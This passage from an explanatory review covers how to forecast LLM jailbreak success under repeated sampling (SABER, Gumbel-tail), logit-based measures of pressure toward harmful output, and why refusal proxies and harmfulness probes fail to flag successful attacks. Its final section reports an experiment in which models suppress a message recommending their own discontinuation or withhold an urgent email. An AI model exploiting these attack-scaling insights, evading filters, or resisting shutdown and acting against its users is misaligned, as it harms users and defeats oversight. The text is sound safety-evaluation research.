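Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this explanation into a forecasting method called SABER. They assume that the success probability θ varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^(α − 1)(1 − θ)^(β − 1). A smaller α puts more requests near zero, and a larger β puts fewer near one. A request with probability θ survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the share of requests that have not yet succeeded:

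1 − ASR@N = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β) ≈ C·N^(−α) for large N.

B is the beta function, the constant that makes the density integrate to one. C depends on α and β but not on N. If α and β are both 1, every value of θ is equally likely and the failure share is exactly 1/(N + 1), so it is 50% after one attempt and 1% after 99.

To estimate α and β, the tester makes n attempts on each request and counts the successes. Under these assumptions the counts follow a Beta-binomial distribution, and the tester chooses the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. The simplest forecast then replaces the unknown constant C with the ASR already measured at n attempts:

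ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)·(n/N)^α.

Feng and colleagues call this the anchored estimator. Suppose 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4. Increasing the number of attempts to 1,000 multiplies the 40% of requests that have not succeeded by (1/10)^0.4, or about 0.40. That leaves 16%, so the forecast for ASR@1000 is about 84%.

A simpler method is to put k/n for each request into 1 − (1 − k/n)^N. This goes wrong for requests with no successes in the sample, because it forecasts that they will never succeed. Feng and colleagues compared the two methods on 159 harmful requests, using three attacks, two models and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates and forecast ASR@1000 from samples of 100. The average error was 1.66 percentage points for SABER and 12.04 for the simpler method. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for SABER, but the 12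 errors in its results table average 1.66.) SABER's largest error was a forecast of 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%.

In the same experiments, which of two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini worked better depended on the number of attempts. A model trained to write adversarial suffixes had a higher ASR@1 than random changes to the text, but random changes were ahead by the 15th attempt. After 1,000 attempts, random changes had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the suffixes. According to the fitted distributions, random changes overtook the suffixes because they left fewer requests nearly impossible. The distribution for the suffix attack (α = 0.16, β = 0.44) implies an ASR@1 of about 27%, but gives many requests a success probability very close to zero. The distribution for random changes (α = 0.37, β = 2.14) has fewer such requests, although it implies an ASR@1 of only about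 15%.

A higher α means that the ASR approaches 100% faster. Feng and colleagues remark at one point that risk grows quickly when α is small, but their formula implies the opposite. In the example with an ASR@100 of 60%, reaching 95% would take about 18,000 attempts per request if α is 0.4 and about 1,300 if it is 0.8. A small error in α can therefore greatly change the estimate of how many attempts an attacker would need. Testing more requests improves the estimate of α more than testing each one exhaustively. In a simulation with a total of 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues got the most precise α from about 1,000 requests with 10 attempts each.

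The Beta distribution is a convenient assumption but does not always fit, and it passed a goodness-of-fit test in only 9 of the 12 combinations. It also assumes that every request has some chance of succeeding, and 100 failed attempts are too few to distinguish a probability of zero from one of 0.1%. If 20% of the requests in the worked example were impossible and α were 0.4 for the rest, ASR@1000 would be 72% instead of 84%, and more attempts could never raise it above 80%. Feng and colleagues describe an extension that adds a separate share of impossible requests, but a small sample contains little information about that share.

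In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the power law itself. Biroli's attack added random noise to the numerical representation of each of 400 harmful requests, up to 10,000 times per request. In one experiment, the exponent rose steadily from about 0.1 after two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred. Biroli explains this with a nearly log-normal distribution of success probabilities, which has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution. Biroli fitted both distributions to at most 100 noisy copies per request and then extrapolated to 10,000. The Beta forecast of the share of requests still unbroken was off by a factor of about 1.7 on one Qwen model and 2 on another, while Biroli's was off by about 1.2 on both. However, Biroli's forecasts also used up to 300 answers per copy, which the Beta forecasts did not.

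If the exponent rises with N, a forecast with a fixed exponent will underestimate the eventual ASR. In line with this, Feng and colleagues report that SABER's remaining errors are mostly underestimates, and Hughes and colleagues consistently underestimated ASR for the models that turned out to be most vulnerable. A fixed exponent still seems adequate for forecasting from 100 attempts to 1,000, where SABER's errors were small, but it is riskier over longer ranges. Biroli also shows that the curve changes shape once only the hardest request in a finite set is left. The failure share then falls exponentially, so the end of a curve may reflect the size of the test set and not the model.

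### Forecasting the worst query

SABER predicts what happens when an attacker makes more attempts on the same requests. A developer preparing a release also needs to know what happens when users send far more different queries than the test contained. Jones and colleagues, whose definition of elicitation probability appeared earlier, separate three risks in a deployment of n queries:

- Worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among the n queries.
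- Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.5.
- Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one bad output if the model answers each query once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can differ greatly. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the worst-query risk is 0.001% and no query exceeds the threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63%. If one query has a probability of 60% and the rest have zero, the aggregate risk is about the same, but a developer could remove it by fixing that query.

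All three depend on the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, most of which will be missing from a small test set. Jones and colleagues extrapolate to them by converting each elicitation probability into an elicitation score:

ψ = −log(−log p).

The score rises with p and maps values between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ becomes nearly linear in ψ at high scores. The tail of a Gumbel distribution behaves this way, which gives the Gumbel-tail method its name. The method ranks the test queries, fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, and extends the line to rarer queries.

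The line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the one-in-1,000 query has 1%. Then −log p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. It would fall by a third again, to 3.1, for the one-in-10,000 query, which is a probability of about 4.6%, and the one-in-100,000 query would have a probability of about 13%. A developer could therefore predict a fairly serious failure from a test in which no query elicited the behavior more than about 1% of the time.

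Jones and colleagues tested this on 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, the main experiments replaced the probability of any harmful answer with the probability of one specific harmful sentence, read directly from the model. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a baseline that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

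A factor of ten is a generous standard, and some forecasts missed by much more. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If this average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method's average error was smaller for behavior frequency, at 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.7 for the baseline.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment, closer to what a tester without access to the model's probabilities would do. They sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those with a keyword that a useful answer would contain. Their forecasts of worst-query risk had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the worst query in the test would remain the worst gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude. This is encouraging,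 but the forecasts went no further than 10,000 queries, and a keyword can appear in an answer that isn't useful.

### Assumptions behind the forecasts

The formulas for ASR@N assume that the attempts are independent. This is reasonable when a tester sends the same prompt in separate conversations and the model samples a new answer each time. At a temperature of zero, however, repeated answers are often identical, and 100 copies of one answer contain no more information than the first. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, recommends counting the distinct answers to each request and dividing by N. The median of this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in its main experiments. Although a low ratio is a clear warning, a high one doesn't prove independence. If a provider restricts accounts that send many suspicious requests, later attempts will be less likely to succeed,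 however varied the answers are.

Real attackers also learn from failure. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of success on the first attempt, and each refusal helps the attacker raise that chance by one percentage point. The attacker then has about a 90% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts, compared with 18% if the chance stays at 1%. Jones and colleagues restrict their misuse forecasts to attackers who don't adapt, and Biroli excludes attacks that revise a prompt step by step. A forecast based on independent attempts is therefore likely to be too low for a skilled attacker.

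Both kinds of forecast also assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as later ones. Feng and colleagues warn that α and β may change if the requests, attack, model or judge change. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past usage or a small trial release, but users may change what they ask once a more capable model is available. Whether test queries resemble production traffic is an empirical question, covered later.

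Even a test set drawn at random from the right distribution may be too small to include queries from the tail. If one query in 10,000 belongs to an especially dangerous kind, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. A line fitted to the test's ten highest scores would then describe only the ordinary queries. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes a similar limit for simulated deployments, which lose resolution when a behavior is rare enough.

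Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the Gumbel-tail method can fail on real user prompts. For prompts marked as toxic, they measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The method's forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for 2,050 others. The researchers had split the prompts at random, so a change in what users asked cannot explain the failure.

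Their analysis also helps explain why the rate of underestimates was only 34%. With ten points, the standard way of assigning a rarity to each score makes the fitted line too steep on average, so the forecast tends to be too high even when the true tail is straight. The Gumbel-tail method's tendency to overestimate is therefore probably due in part to the fitting procedure. This tendency offers little protection when the tail bends upward or the test set lacks a dangerous kind of query, so a low forecast should not reassure a developer who has reason to suspect either.

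Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model, instead of changing the forecast, so that the scores in a small sample predict the highest scores in a larger one. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced this error by a median factor of 3.3 for one small model. The training set must be large enough to include some of the rare dangerous inputs, so the method probably can't help with a kind of query that the developer has never collected.

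## Reading the push from the model's own probabilities

A tester who can read the model's probabilities doesn't have to wait for a behavior to appear in samples. Before each token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit. A function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

probability of token v = exp(z_v / T) ÷ (sum of exp(z_u / T) over all tokens u).

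Here z_v is the logit of token v and T is the temperature. If an input raises one token's logit by 1 and doesn't change the others, that token's log-odds rise by 1 at a temperature of 1. The sum cancels in the ratio of two tokens' probabilities, so the log of that ratio is the difference between their logits, divided by T. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to test 41 open-weight models on 192 short passages. For each passage, it subtracts the log-probability of one location, such as "basket", from that of another, such as "box". This measures the model's preference between the two words, but it would not show whether a context made both less likely.

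The probabilities also depend on the sampler, which often discards unlikely tokens before drawing one. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p (*DoubtLess*, 2026). For Qwen3 models in reasoning mode, the recommended settings are a temperature of 0.6, a k of 20 and a p of 0.95. Under these settings, a token with a raw probability of 0.1% will often have no chance of appearing, so a tester who reads the raw logits may measure a risk that users of that system don't face.

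The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, each given the input and the tokens before it. A three-token answer with conditional probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36. The elicitation probability is the sum of these products over every answer that shows the behavior, but there are far too many answers to add up. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, calculate that GPT-2, a small model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token outputs. Testers therefore usually read something smaller, such as the probability of one token, one phrase or each option on a short list.

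### Shifts that samples hide

Suppose a context raises the probability of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in 10,000. The odds rise 100-fold and the log-odds by 4.6, which is a very strong push. But a tester who samples 100 answers with the context has a 99% chance of seeing no harmful answer. The tester could see the shift clearly by reading the model's probabilities instead.

This situation is common because training often makes models very consistent. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked models to answer opinion surveys as a particular person. On more than half of the questions, a model playing the same person always gave the same answer, and its probabilities were concentrated on one option.

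Suppose a model must rate a film as low, middle or high, and a tester wants to know how far a review pushes the model toward "high". The table compares four ways to measure the shift in the model's answer distribution for three invented reviews. "Low" remains the most probable answer in every row, so a tester who looked only at the top answer would conclude that none of the reviews had any effect.

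| Context | Low / middle / high | Change in probability of "high" | Change in log-odds of "high" | KL divergence | Targeted persuasion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% / 8% / 2% | – | – | – | – |
| Lukewarm review | 50% / 48% / 2% | 0 | 0 | 0.566 | +0.20 |
| Glowing review | 82% / 8% / 10% | +8 points | +1.69 | 0.085 | +0.08 |
| Harsh review | 99.5% / 0.45% / 0.05% | −1.95 points | −3.71 | 0.085 | −0.06 |

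The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the whole distribution has changed:

KL = sum over answers of after × ln(after / before).

Du and colleagues used KL divergence as their persuasion score when they studied how added text changes a model's answers about familiar people and places. KL divergence is never negative, so it measures the size of a change but not its direction. The glowing and harsh reviews have the same KL divergence, although they push the model in opposite directions.

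The targeted persuasion score, which Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) introduced in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, adds a direction. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the lowest total cost of moving probability from one distribution to another when the tester sets a cost for each pair of answers. The score is

distance from the original distribution to the target − distance from the new distribution to the target.

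If the target is a single answer, a distribution's distance from it is the sum of each answer's probability times that answer's distance from the target. In the table, "low" is 1 away from the target, "high", and "middle" is 0.5 away, so the original distribution's distance is 0.90 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.94. The lukewarm review reduces this to 0.74, for a score of 0.20, although it leaves the probability of "high" unchanged. If every wrong answer is equally far from the target, the score reduces to the change in the target's probability.

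Partial credit could help measure pressure toward harmful answers, since a move from refusal to partial compliance may matter even if full compliance stays rare. But the tester has to choose the costs, and that choice can change which of two contexts ranks higher. Like percentage points, the score also understates pushes on rare behaviors. For example, the harsh review was a stronger push than the glowing one in log-odds, but the glowing one has the higher targeted persuasion score.

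### Tests of the targeted persuasion score

In their first test, Nguyen, Du and colleagues asked 500 questions about official languages to Qwen 2.5 7B, each after a false statement, such as that Brazil's official language is French. Scores were generally higher when the model's top answer changed to match the false statement. Some statements scored high without changing the top answer, so they had made the false answer much more probable but not quite the most probable.

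The second test used 100 words with four meanings each. Sentences that used a word in one sense should push the model toward that definition and away from the others. The average score for the intended meaning was significantly above zero for all but 7.75% of the 400 meanings, and the scores for the other meanings were always significantly below zero. The researchers also compared a version of the score that penalizes similar meanings less with one that does not. The gap between the two versions closely followed the similarity of the meanings, but this mostly confirms that the formula works as designed, since the penalties were based on similarity.

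In a third test, the researchers combined nine positive reviews of each film with one negative review and moved the negative one through all ten positions. They tested four sizes of Qwen 2.5. The models' probabilities showed that the negative review had more influence at the beginning or end than in the middle, especially on the smallest model. The ratings the models gave did not show this pattern.

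Direction also mattered when Qwen 2.5 7B rated political sentences on a left-to-right scale. Adding five examples rated by experts moved its ratings toward the experts' on social issues (average score 0.062) but away from them on economic issues (average −0.072). The KL divergence would have counted both shifts as persuasion.

All these tasks had a short list of possible answers. The experiments used only the next token's probabilities, which can mislead if two answers begin with the same token. The score also can't be applied directly to open-ended text, and most harmful answers are open-ended.

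### Probabilities too small to sample

Early work on very rare outputs asked a different question from the one a jailbreak tester asks. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, drew random inputs from a defined distribution, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. The model always chose its most probable next token, and they estimated how often this would be a particular target token:

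Pr[ M(x) = t ], with x ~ D.

In this setting, all the randomness is in the input x, so a probability of one in a million means that one random input in a million makes the target the top token. An elicitation probability instead holds the input fixed and takes the randomness from the model's sampling, so it is the chance that a particular prompt will produce the target.

The models had one, two or four layers, which made it possible to measure the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. The target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method then had only 65,536 model runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the targets even once. Wu and Hilton tried two approaches:

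- Importance sampling works as it does for outputs, except that it alters the distribution of inputs instead of the model. It needs to find inputs that actually produce the target.
- Activation extrapolation runs ordinary inputs, records the model's internal activations, and estimates how often activations from the same distribution would produce the target. The better version splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines them across inputs, so that 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion artificial activations.

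Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. However, the comparison depended on how Wu and Hilton scored errors. Their loss was p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. The loss is undefined for an estimate of zero, which the methods often returned, so Wu and Hilton used the true probabilities to fit a correction to each method's outputs.

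In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026), Parulekar and Liu objected that nobody would have these true probabilities when they needed an estimate. They proposed a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the tester choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also proposed an estimator that breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. It simulates a population of activations, keeps those that bring the target token closest to being the top choice, then copies and varies them. It repeats this with a higher threshold each time until the target is the top choice. If a tenth of the population passes each of seven thresholds, the estimated probability is 0.1⁷, or one in ten million.

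On the same benchmark, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, the new estimator beat all the earlier methods on two of the three models and roughly tied with the recombination method on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough might reasonably prefer that bias. The new method draws its simulated activations from a fitted distribution, and it produced some severe underestimates where that distribution had the wrong tails.

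Yang and colleagues estimate rare probabilities for a fixed prompt, which is closer to measuring pressure. Like Angell and colleagues, they use importance sampling, but they alter the model's weights instead of its activations and don't need examples of the rare behavior to train the altered model. They tested more than 300 events on GPT-2 and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma model. For events defined by the presence of certain tokens, with probabilities from one in ten million to one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included.

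The estimates were still rough. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error for events rarer than one in ten million averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. Long outputs make the problem harder because the weight is a product over tokens. If the original model gives each token a probability 10% higher than the altered model does, the weight after 100 tokens is nearly 14,000. The altered model may also miss some of the ways a behavior can happen, in which case the estimate will usually be too low and the samples may not show the error.

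### When a phrase stands in for a behavior

Most harmful behaviors don't correspond to a particular token, so testers often use the probability that the answer will begin with a typical refusal or a typical sign of compliance as a proxy. Some evidence supports this. *SDialog* (2025), which describes a toolkit for dialogue systems, reports that Llama 3 8B gave the first token "I" an average probability of 0.95 on harmful requests. On harmless ones, the most probable first token was "Here", at 0.26. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), 87 of 91 refusals began with the same apology. But the first word that signaled a refusal, such as "cannot", came several tokens later, and an answer that begins with "I" can still comply.

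A longer phrase is more specific but still makes many errors. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the log-probability of "I can't" to measure Llama 3.2 3B's tendency to refuse. The phrase covered about 88% of refusals in a labeled set of 11,000 answers. On a balanced sample, this log-probability had an AUROC of 0.764. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen refusal scores higher than a randomly chosen non-refusal, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The measure is therefore better than chance, but it would rank almost a quarter of such pairs wrongly.

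These errors are particularly dangerous when measuring pressure, because an input can change the wording of refusals without changing how often they happen. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time with and without some added context, but the context reduces the share of refusals that begin with "I can't" from 88% to 44%. The probability of the phrase then falls from 79% to 40%, and its log-odds fall by about 1.8. A tester relying on that phrase would report a strong push toward compliance, even though the model refuses just as often.

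Part of the apparent success of proxies comes from checking them against other proxies. In *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*, Weon and Kang (2026) tested a score meant to detect when two small models disagreed about refusing a request, using only the first 50 characters of each answer. Its AUROC was 0.985 when the correct labels came from a keyword search of the same 50 characters, but 0.592 when they came from a judge that read the full answers. One model opened its answer to a question about stealing a car with "Here's a thinking process" and then refused. Weon and Kang warn that the 0.592 depends on how they labeled refusals, so the example is better evidence of how a proxy can fail than of how often it does.

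Even a very high first-token probability may be a poor predictor of the result. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that one 31-billion-parameter Gemma model gave its most probable first token a probability of 0.995 on math problems. When the researchers forced the model to begin with other tokens, down to the 20th most probable, it got nearly as many answers right. That experiment measured correctness, and the opening of a response may matter more for refusals.

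The format of a question can also make next-token probabilities a poor guide to a model's behavior. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) compared multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity with open-ended versions. They sampled Llama 3.1 8B ten times and Qwen3 8B eight times on each open-ended question. When Llama refused the open-ended version of a question in most samples, its most probable next token on the multiple-choice version was still almost always an answer letter. Neither model's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions predicted how often it refused the open-ended ones.

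The multiple-choice format itself pushes the model away from refusal. When the researchers disabled the ten parts of Llama's attention mechanism that contributed most to the answer letters, the probability of the correct letter fell from 77% to about 65%, and the probability of a typical refusal token rose from under 1% to about 5%. Disabling randomly chosen parts had little effect. A letter's probability is therefore a poor measure of whether the model would share what it knows in conversation, even if it measures the knowledge itself well.

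### Harmful requests and successful attacks

Other testers look inside the model for signs that it has recognized a harmful request. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, August 2026) examined whether scores based on such signs predict which jailbreaks will work. Its method, Active Attention Probing, inserts a short learned probe at a fixed place in the system prompt and records how much the model attends to it. A classifier trained to separate harmful prompts from safe ones turns this measurement into a score. The probe's position is fixed because a jailbreak changes the length and layout of the prompt, which could otherwise change the measurement.

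They tested 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests on Llama 3.1 8B, both plain and wrapped in a jailbreak, and generated the answers without the probe. Wrapping raised the rate of harmful answers from 5% to 27%. The score's AUROC for separating harmful from harmless requests fell from 0.936 to 0.803, which is still fairly good. But among the 100 wrapped harmful requests, its AUROC for separating successful attacks from failed ones was 0.220, meaning that a randomly chosen successful attack scored lower than a randomly chosen failed one 78% of the time.

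A filter using this score, with a threshold meant to block 5% of harmless prompts, blocked 31 of the 73 failed attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones. Four other scores, including one based on the logits of refusal tokens, had the same problem, with AUROCs for success between 0.145 and 0.248.

One plausible reason is that a jailbreak works partly by making a request look harmless to the model. A low score would then suggest that the model is about to comply. Consistent with this, *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) finds that attacks that leave only weak refusal signals inside the model tend to succeed more often than one that leaves these signals almost intact. But a tester can't simply reverse the score. On Mistral, which already complied with 68% of the plain harmful requests, the AUROC for success was 0.491, so the score predicted success no better than chance, even when reversed.

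The model's internal state does contain information about success. Luo and colleagues trained a classifier on the same internal features, using actual outcomes as labels, and its AUROC was 0.930 on the wrapped requests. The AUROC fell to 0.875 on a type of wrapper left out of training and 0.725 on a separate collection of jailbreaks, so testers would need to check the classifier again for new attacks. These figures are also uncertain because there were only 27 successes, all labeled by an automated judge, and a second judge labeled only 14 of them as successes. The harmfulness score's AUROC was 0.220 under both judges, so the reversal on Llama is more certain than the outcome classifier's exact performance.

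### Models that reason, and models behind an interface

Reasoning makes the first token even less informative. If a model writes a chain of reasoning before its answer, the first token belongs to the reasoning. As *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) sets out, the answer's probability is a sum over all the chains the model might write:

p(answer | input) = sum over chains of p(chain | input) × p(answer | input, chain).

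Suppose 10% of chains end with the model 99% likely to comply, and the other 90% end with it 1% likely to. The overall probability of compliance is 10.8%, but a tester who reads the probability after a single chain will get either 99% or 1%. Averaging the probabilities read after many sampled chains gives a better estimate.

There is little evidence on how well opening-token proxies predict the behavior of models that reason. Weon and Kang turned reasoning off for their refusal comparison, and Angell and colleagues tested only models without reasoning, although they describe how to extend their method to models that reason. Until someone measures this directly, testers should judge reasoning models by their final answers rather than their opening phrases.

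A more basic limit is access to the model's probabilities. Anyone can read every logit of a model with public weights, and the experiments on rare outputs, refusal phrases and harmfulness scores all used such models. For other models, the provider decides what to return, which may be log-probabilities for a few of the most probable tokens or only text. If the least probable token listed has a probability of 0.01%, the tester knows only that an unlisted refusal token has at most that probability, and can't detect even large changes in its log-odds below that level. If the provider also hides the reasoning, the tester can't read the answer's probability given a known chain of thought and can only sample repeatedly.

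## Experiments that change one part of the input or the reasoning

Sampling can show how often a model misbehaves in a scenario, but not which part of the scenario causes it. If a model resists being shut down in 20% of runs, it may have a general tendency to protect itself, or the scenario may contain wording that would push it toward almost any behavior. *Propensity Inference*, by Järviniemi and colleagues, argues that the best way to tell these explanations apart is to vary one feature, such as the threat of shutdown, and measure how the rate changes. Researchers can do the same with a model's written reasoning by replacing one sentence and letting the model continue from there.

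### Twelve factors varied independently

*Propensity Inference* used 11 simulated workplace environments derived from six basic scenarios. Each gave the model a chance for unsanctioned behavior, meaning actions that violate norms or human intentions. In one, the model chooses which messages a chief executive should see, and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the model. In another, a user asks the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and the model can fail to send it. For each environment, the judge, GPT-5, had a specific description of the behavior to look for.

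Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 factors. They called six of them strategic because these factors should matter to a model that acts deliberately to achieve its own ends.

| Factor | What changed | Effect on unsanctioned behavior |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategic** | | |
| Goal instruction | Whether the system prompt gives the model a goal | Among the largest |
| Goal conflict | Whether the humans' goals conflict with the model's | Among the largest |
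| Threat | Whether the model faces replacement or restriction | Less consistent in direction |
| Oversight | Whether humans will review the model's actions | Seldom large, inconsistent |
| Efficacy | Whether the unsanctioned action would work | Small |
| Privacy | Whether humans can supposedly read its reasoning | Less consistent in direction |
| **Non-strategic** | | |
| Anti-misalignment instruction | Whether the prompt discourages acts humans would disapprove of | Among the largest |
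| Independence instruction | Whether the prompt encourages acting alone or consulting humans | Among the largest |
| Reasoning instruction | How the prompt tells the model to think | Smaller than for the other instructions |
| Filler | How much irrelevant material there is | Varies by developer |
| Date | When the scenario takes place | No consistent direction |
| Reasoning tag | The label around the model's reasoning | Very small |

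For each run, the researchers drew a value for every factor at random, independently of the others. Runs with and without a goal conflict therefore had the same mix of threats, instructions and dates on average, and one set of runs could serve for all 12 comparisons. They collected 628,653 runs from 23 models and fitted a logistic regression:

log-odds of unsanctioned behavior = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂).

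F₁ to F₁₂ are the values of the factors in a run, and each c is the amount a value adds to the log-odds. The intercept b is the starting level, which differs for each pair of model and environment. The difference between the c terms for two values of the same factor is a change in log-odds, so its exponential is an odds ratio. Suppose b is −3, which corresponds to a rate of 4.7%. If a goal conflict adds 0.7, the odds double and the rate rises to 9.1%. If an instruction against misaligned action then subtracts 1.1, the odds fall to a third and the rate drops to 3.2%.

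This regression assumes that the factors' effects add up on the log-odds scale. That is a substantial assumption, because a strategic model should respond more to a threat when its action could remove the threat. Without terms for such combinations, the regression averages over them. On a few pairs of models and environments, the researchers compared their regression with the best possible prediction from the scenario's settings. A larger regression that included details specific to each environment captured roughly half of what was predictable on average, and the 12-factor version often captured much less. The odds ratios are therefore average effects over the scenarios tested, and the effect in any one scenario could be quite different.

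### The largest effects

The four largest effects came from goal instructions, goal conflict, instructions against misaligned action, and instructions about independence. To find the direction of effects as well as their size, the researchers also fitted a regression to each of the 253 model-environment pairs. Where a goal instruction or goal conflict had a statistically significant effect, it increased unsanctioned behavior 92% of the time, as they had predicted. This suggests that the effect is fairly general rather than specific to one scenario.

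However, the 92% excludes the many pairs without a significant effect. In 74 of the 253 pairs, the model never showed the behavior. GPT-5 showed it in only one of the 11 environments. When a behavior is this rare, the regression has little information about what affects it, so its estimates stay close to the prior, its starting assumption about likely effect sizes. For this reason, the researchers left six models out of one of their main comparisons.

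A large odds ratio also doesn't show why the model acted. Goal conflict had an especially large effect on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, mostly because of the chip-purchase environment. These models almost always sent the email when there was no conflict, but when there was one, they often held it back and asked the user for clarification, even though the matter was urgent. That counted as unsanctioned behavior, but checking with the user is a reasonable response to a tense situation. More capable models were generally more sensitive to goal conflict, but this example is a reason not to interpret that trend as growing disloyalty.

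Whether the unsanctioned action would work had little effect on how often the models took it. A model that misbehaves to bring about a result should do it less when the result is out of reach, so Järviniemi and colleagues treat this as some evidence that the models were responding more to the prominent features of the story than to consequences. They caution that they don't know whether the models understood that the action would fail, and that the text conveying this was often subtle, while goal conflicts and threats could take up several paragraphs. An odds ratio measures the effect of the particular text a researcher wrote, so a blunter statement that the action was futile might have had a larger effect.

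The study also compared the strategic factors as a group with the other factors. It calculated the strategic share by averaging how much the strategic factors improved the regression's fit when added first and when added last, then dividing by the improvement from all 12 factors. For example, suppose the strategic factors alone improve the fit by 60 units, the others alone by 50, and all of them together by 100. The strategic factors then add 60 units when added first and 50 (100 minus 50) when added last, so their share is 55%. The actual share was slightly over half, with most models between 30% and 70%, and it showed no clear trend with capability. The researchers are unsure how to interpret this result, and its implications for scheming are hard to judge because the share depends on which factors they chose and how vividly they wrote them.

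### Scenarios tuned until they misbehave

The first versions of these environments typically produced no unsanctioned behavior, so the researchers revised them until some appeared, sometimes trying around a dozen changes or rewriting large parts. This is common in research on misaligned models, and it is acceptable if the aim is only to show that a failure is possible. But it can invalidate a later experiment on the causes of the failure. This problem is called circular analysis, in which a researcher selects a scenario because of its result, then analyzes that result as if the selection had not happened.

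Suppose a researcher writes 20 versions of a scenario in which the model faces replacement. Because of a quirk in its wording, one version has a misbehavior rate of 30%, while the others have rates of about 2%. The researcher keeps that version, then removes the threat of replacement to see whether it mattered. This edit also disrupts the quirk, and the rate falls to 2%. The odds ratio is 21, so the threat appears to push the model very strongly toward misbehavior, but removing any other paragraph might have had the same effect.

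This is a case of regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. If a scenario has been tuned until the model misbehaves, almost any change to it will lower the rate of misbehavior, so it is a mistake to attribute the whole difference to the threat. Running the chosen version thousands of times doesn't solve the problem, because its 30% rate is real and not a product of chance.

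Järviniemi and colleagues tested revisions on randomly chosen combinations of the factors and kept those that raised the average rate across them. A revision that worked only when a threat was present would therefore have had less of an advantage. They also picked the models for these tests at random, so that the environments would not be tuned to the weaknesses of one model.

The first precaution was incomplete because the random draws were uneven. To see more of the rare behavior, the researchers included a goal conflict in 75% of runs and a goal instruction in 89%. Revisions that worked well with a goal conflict therefore counted for more, which could make the rate without one look too low and the effect of the conflict too large. The researchers acknowledge this bias but don't think it is major. The small effects of the date and the reasoning tag are mildly reassuring because the behavior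 did not disappear after every trivial edit. But changing a date disturbs a scenario much less than removing several paragraphs about a conflict.

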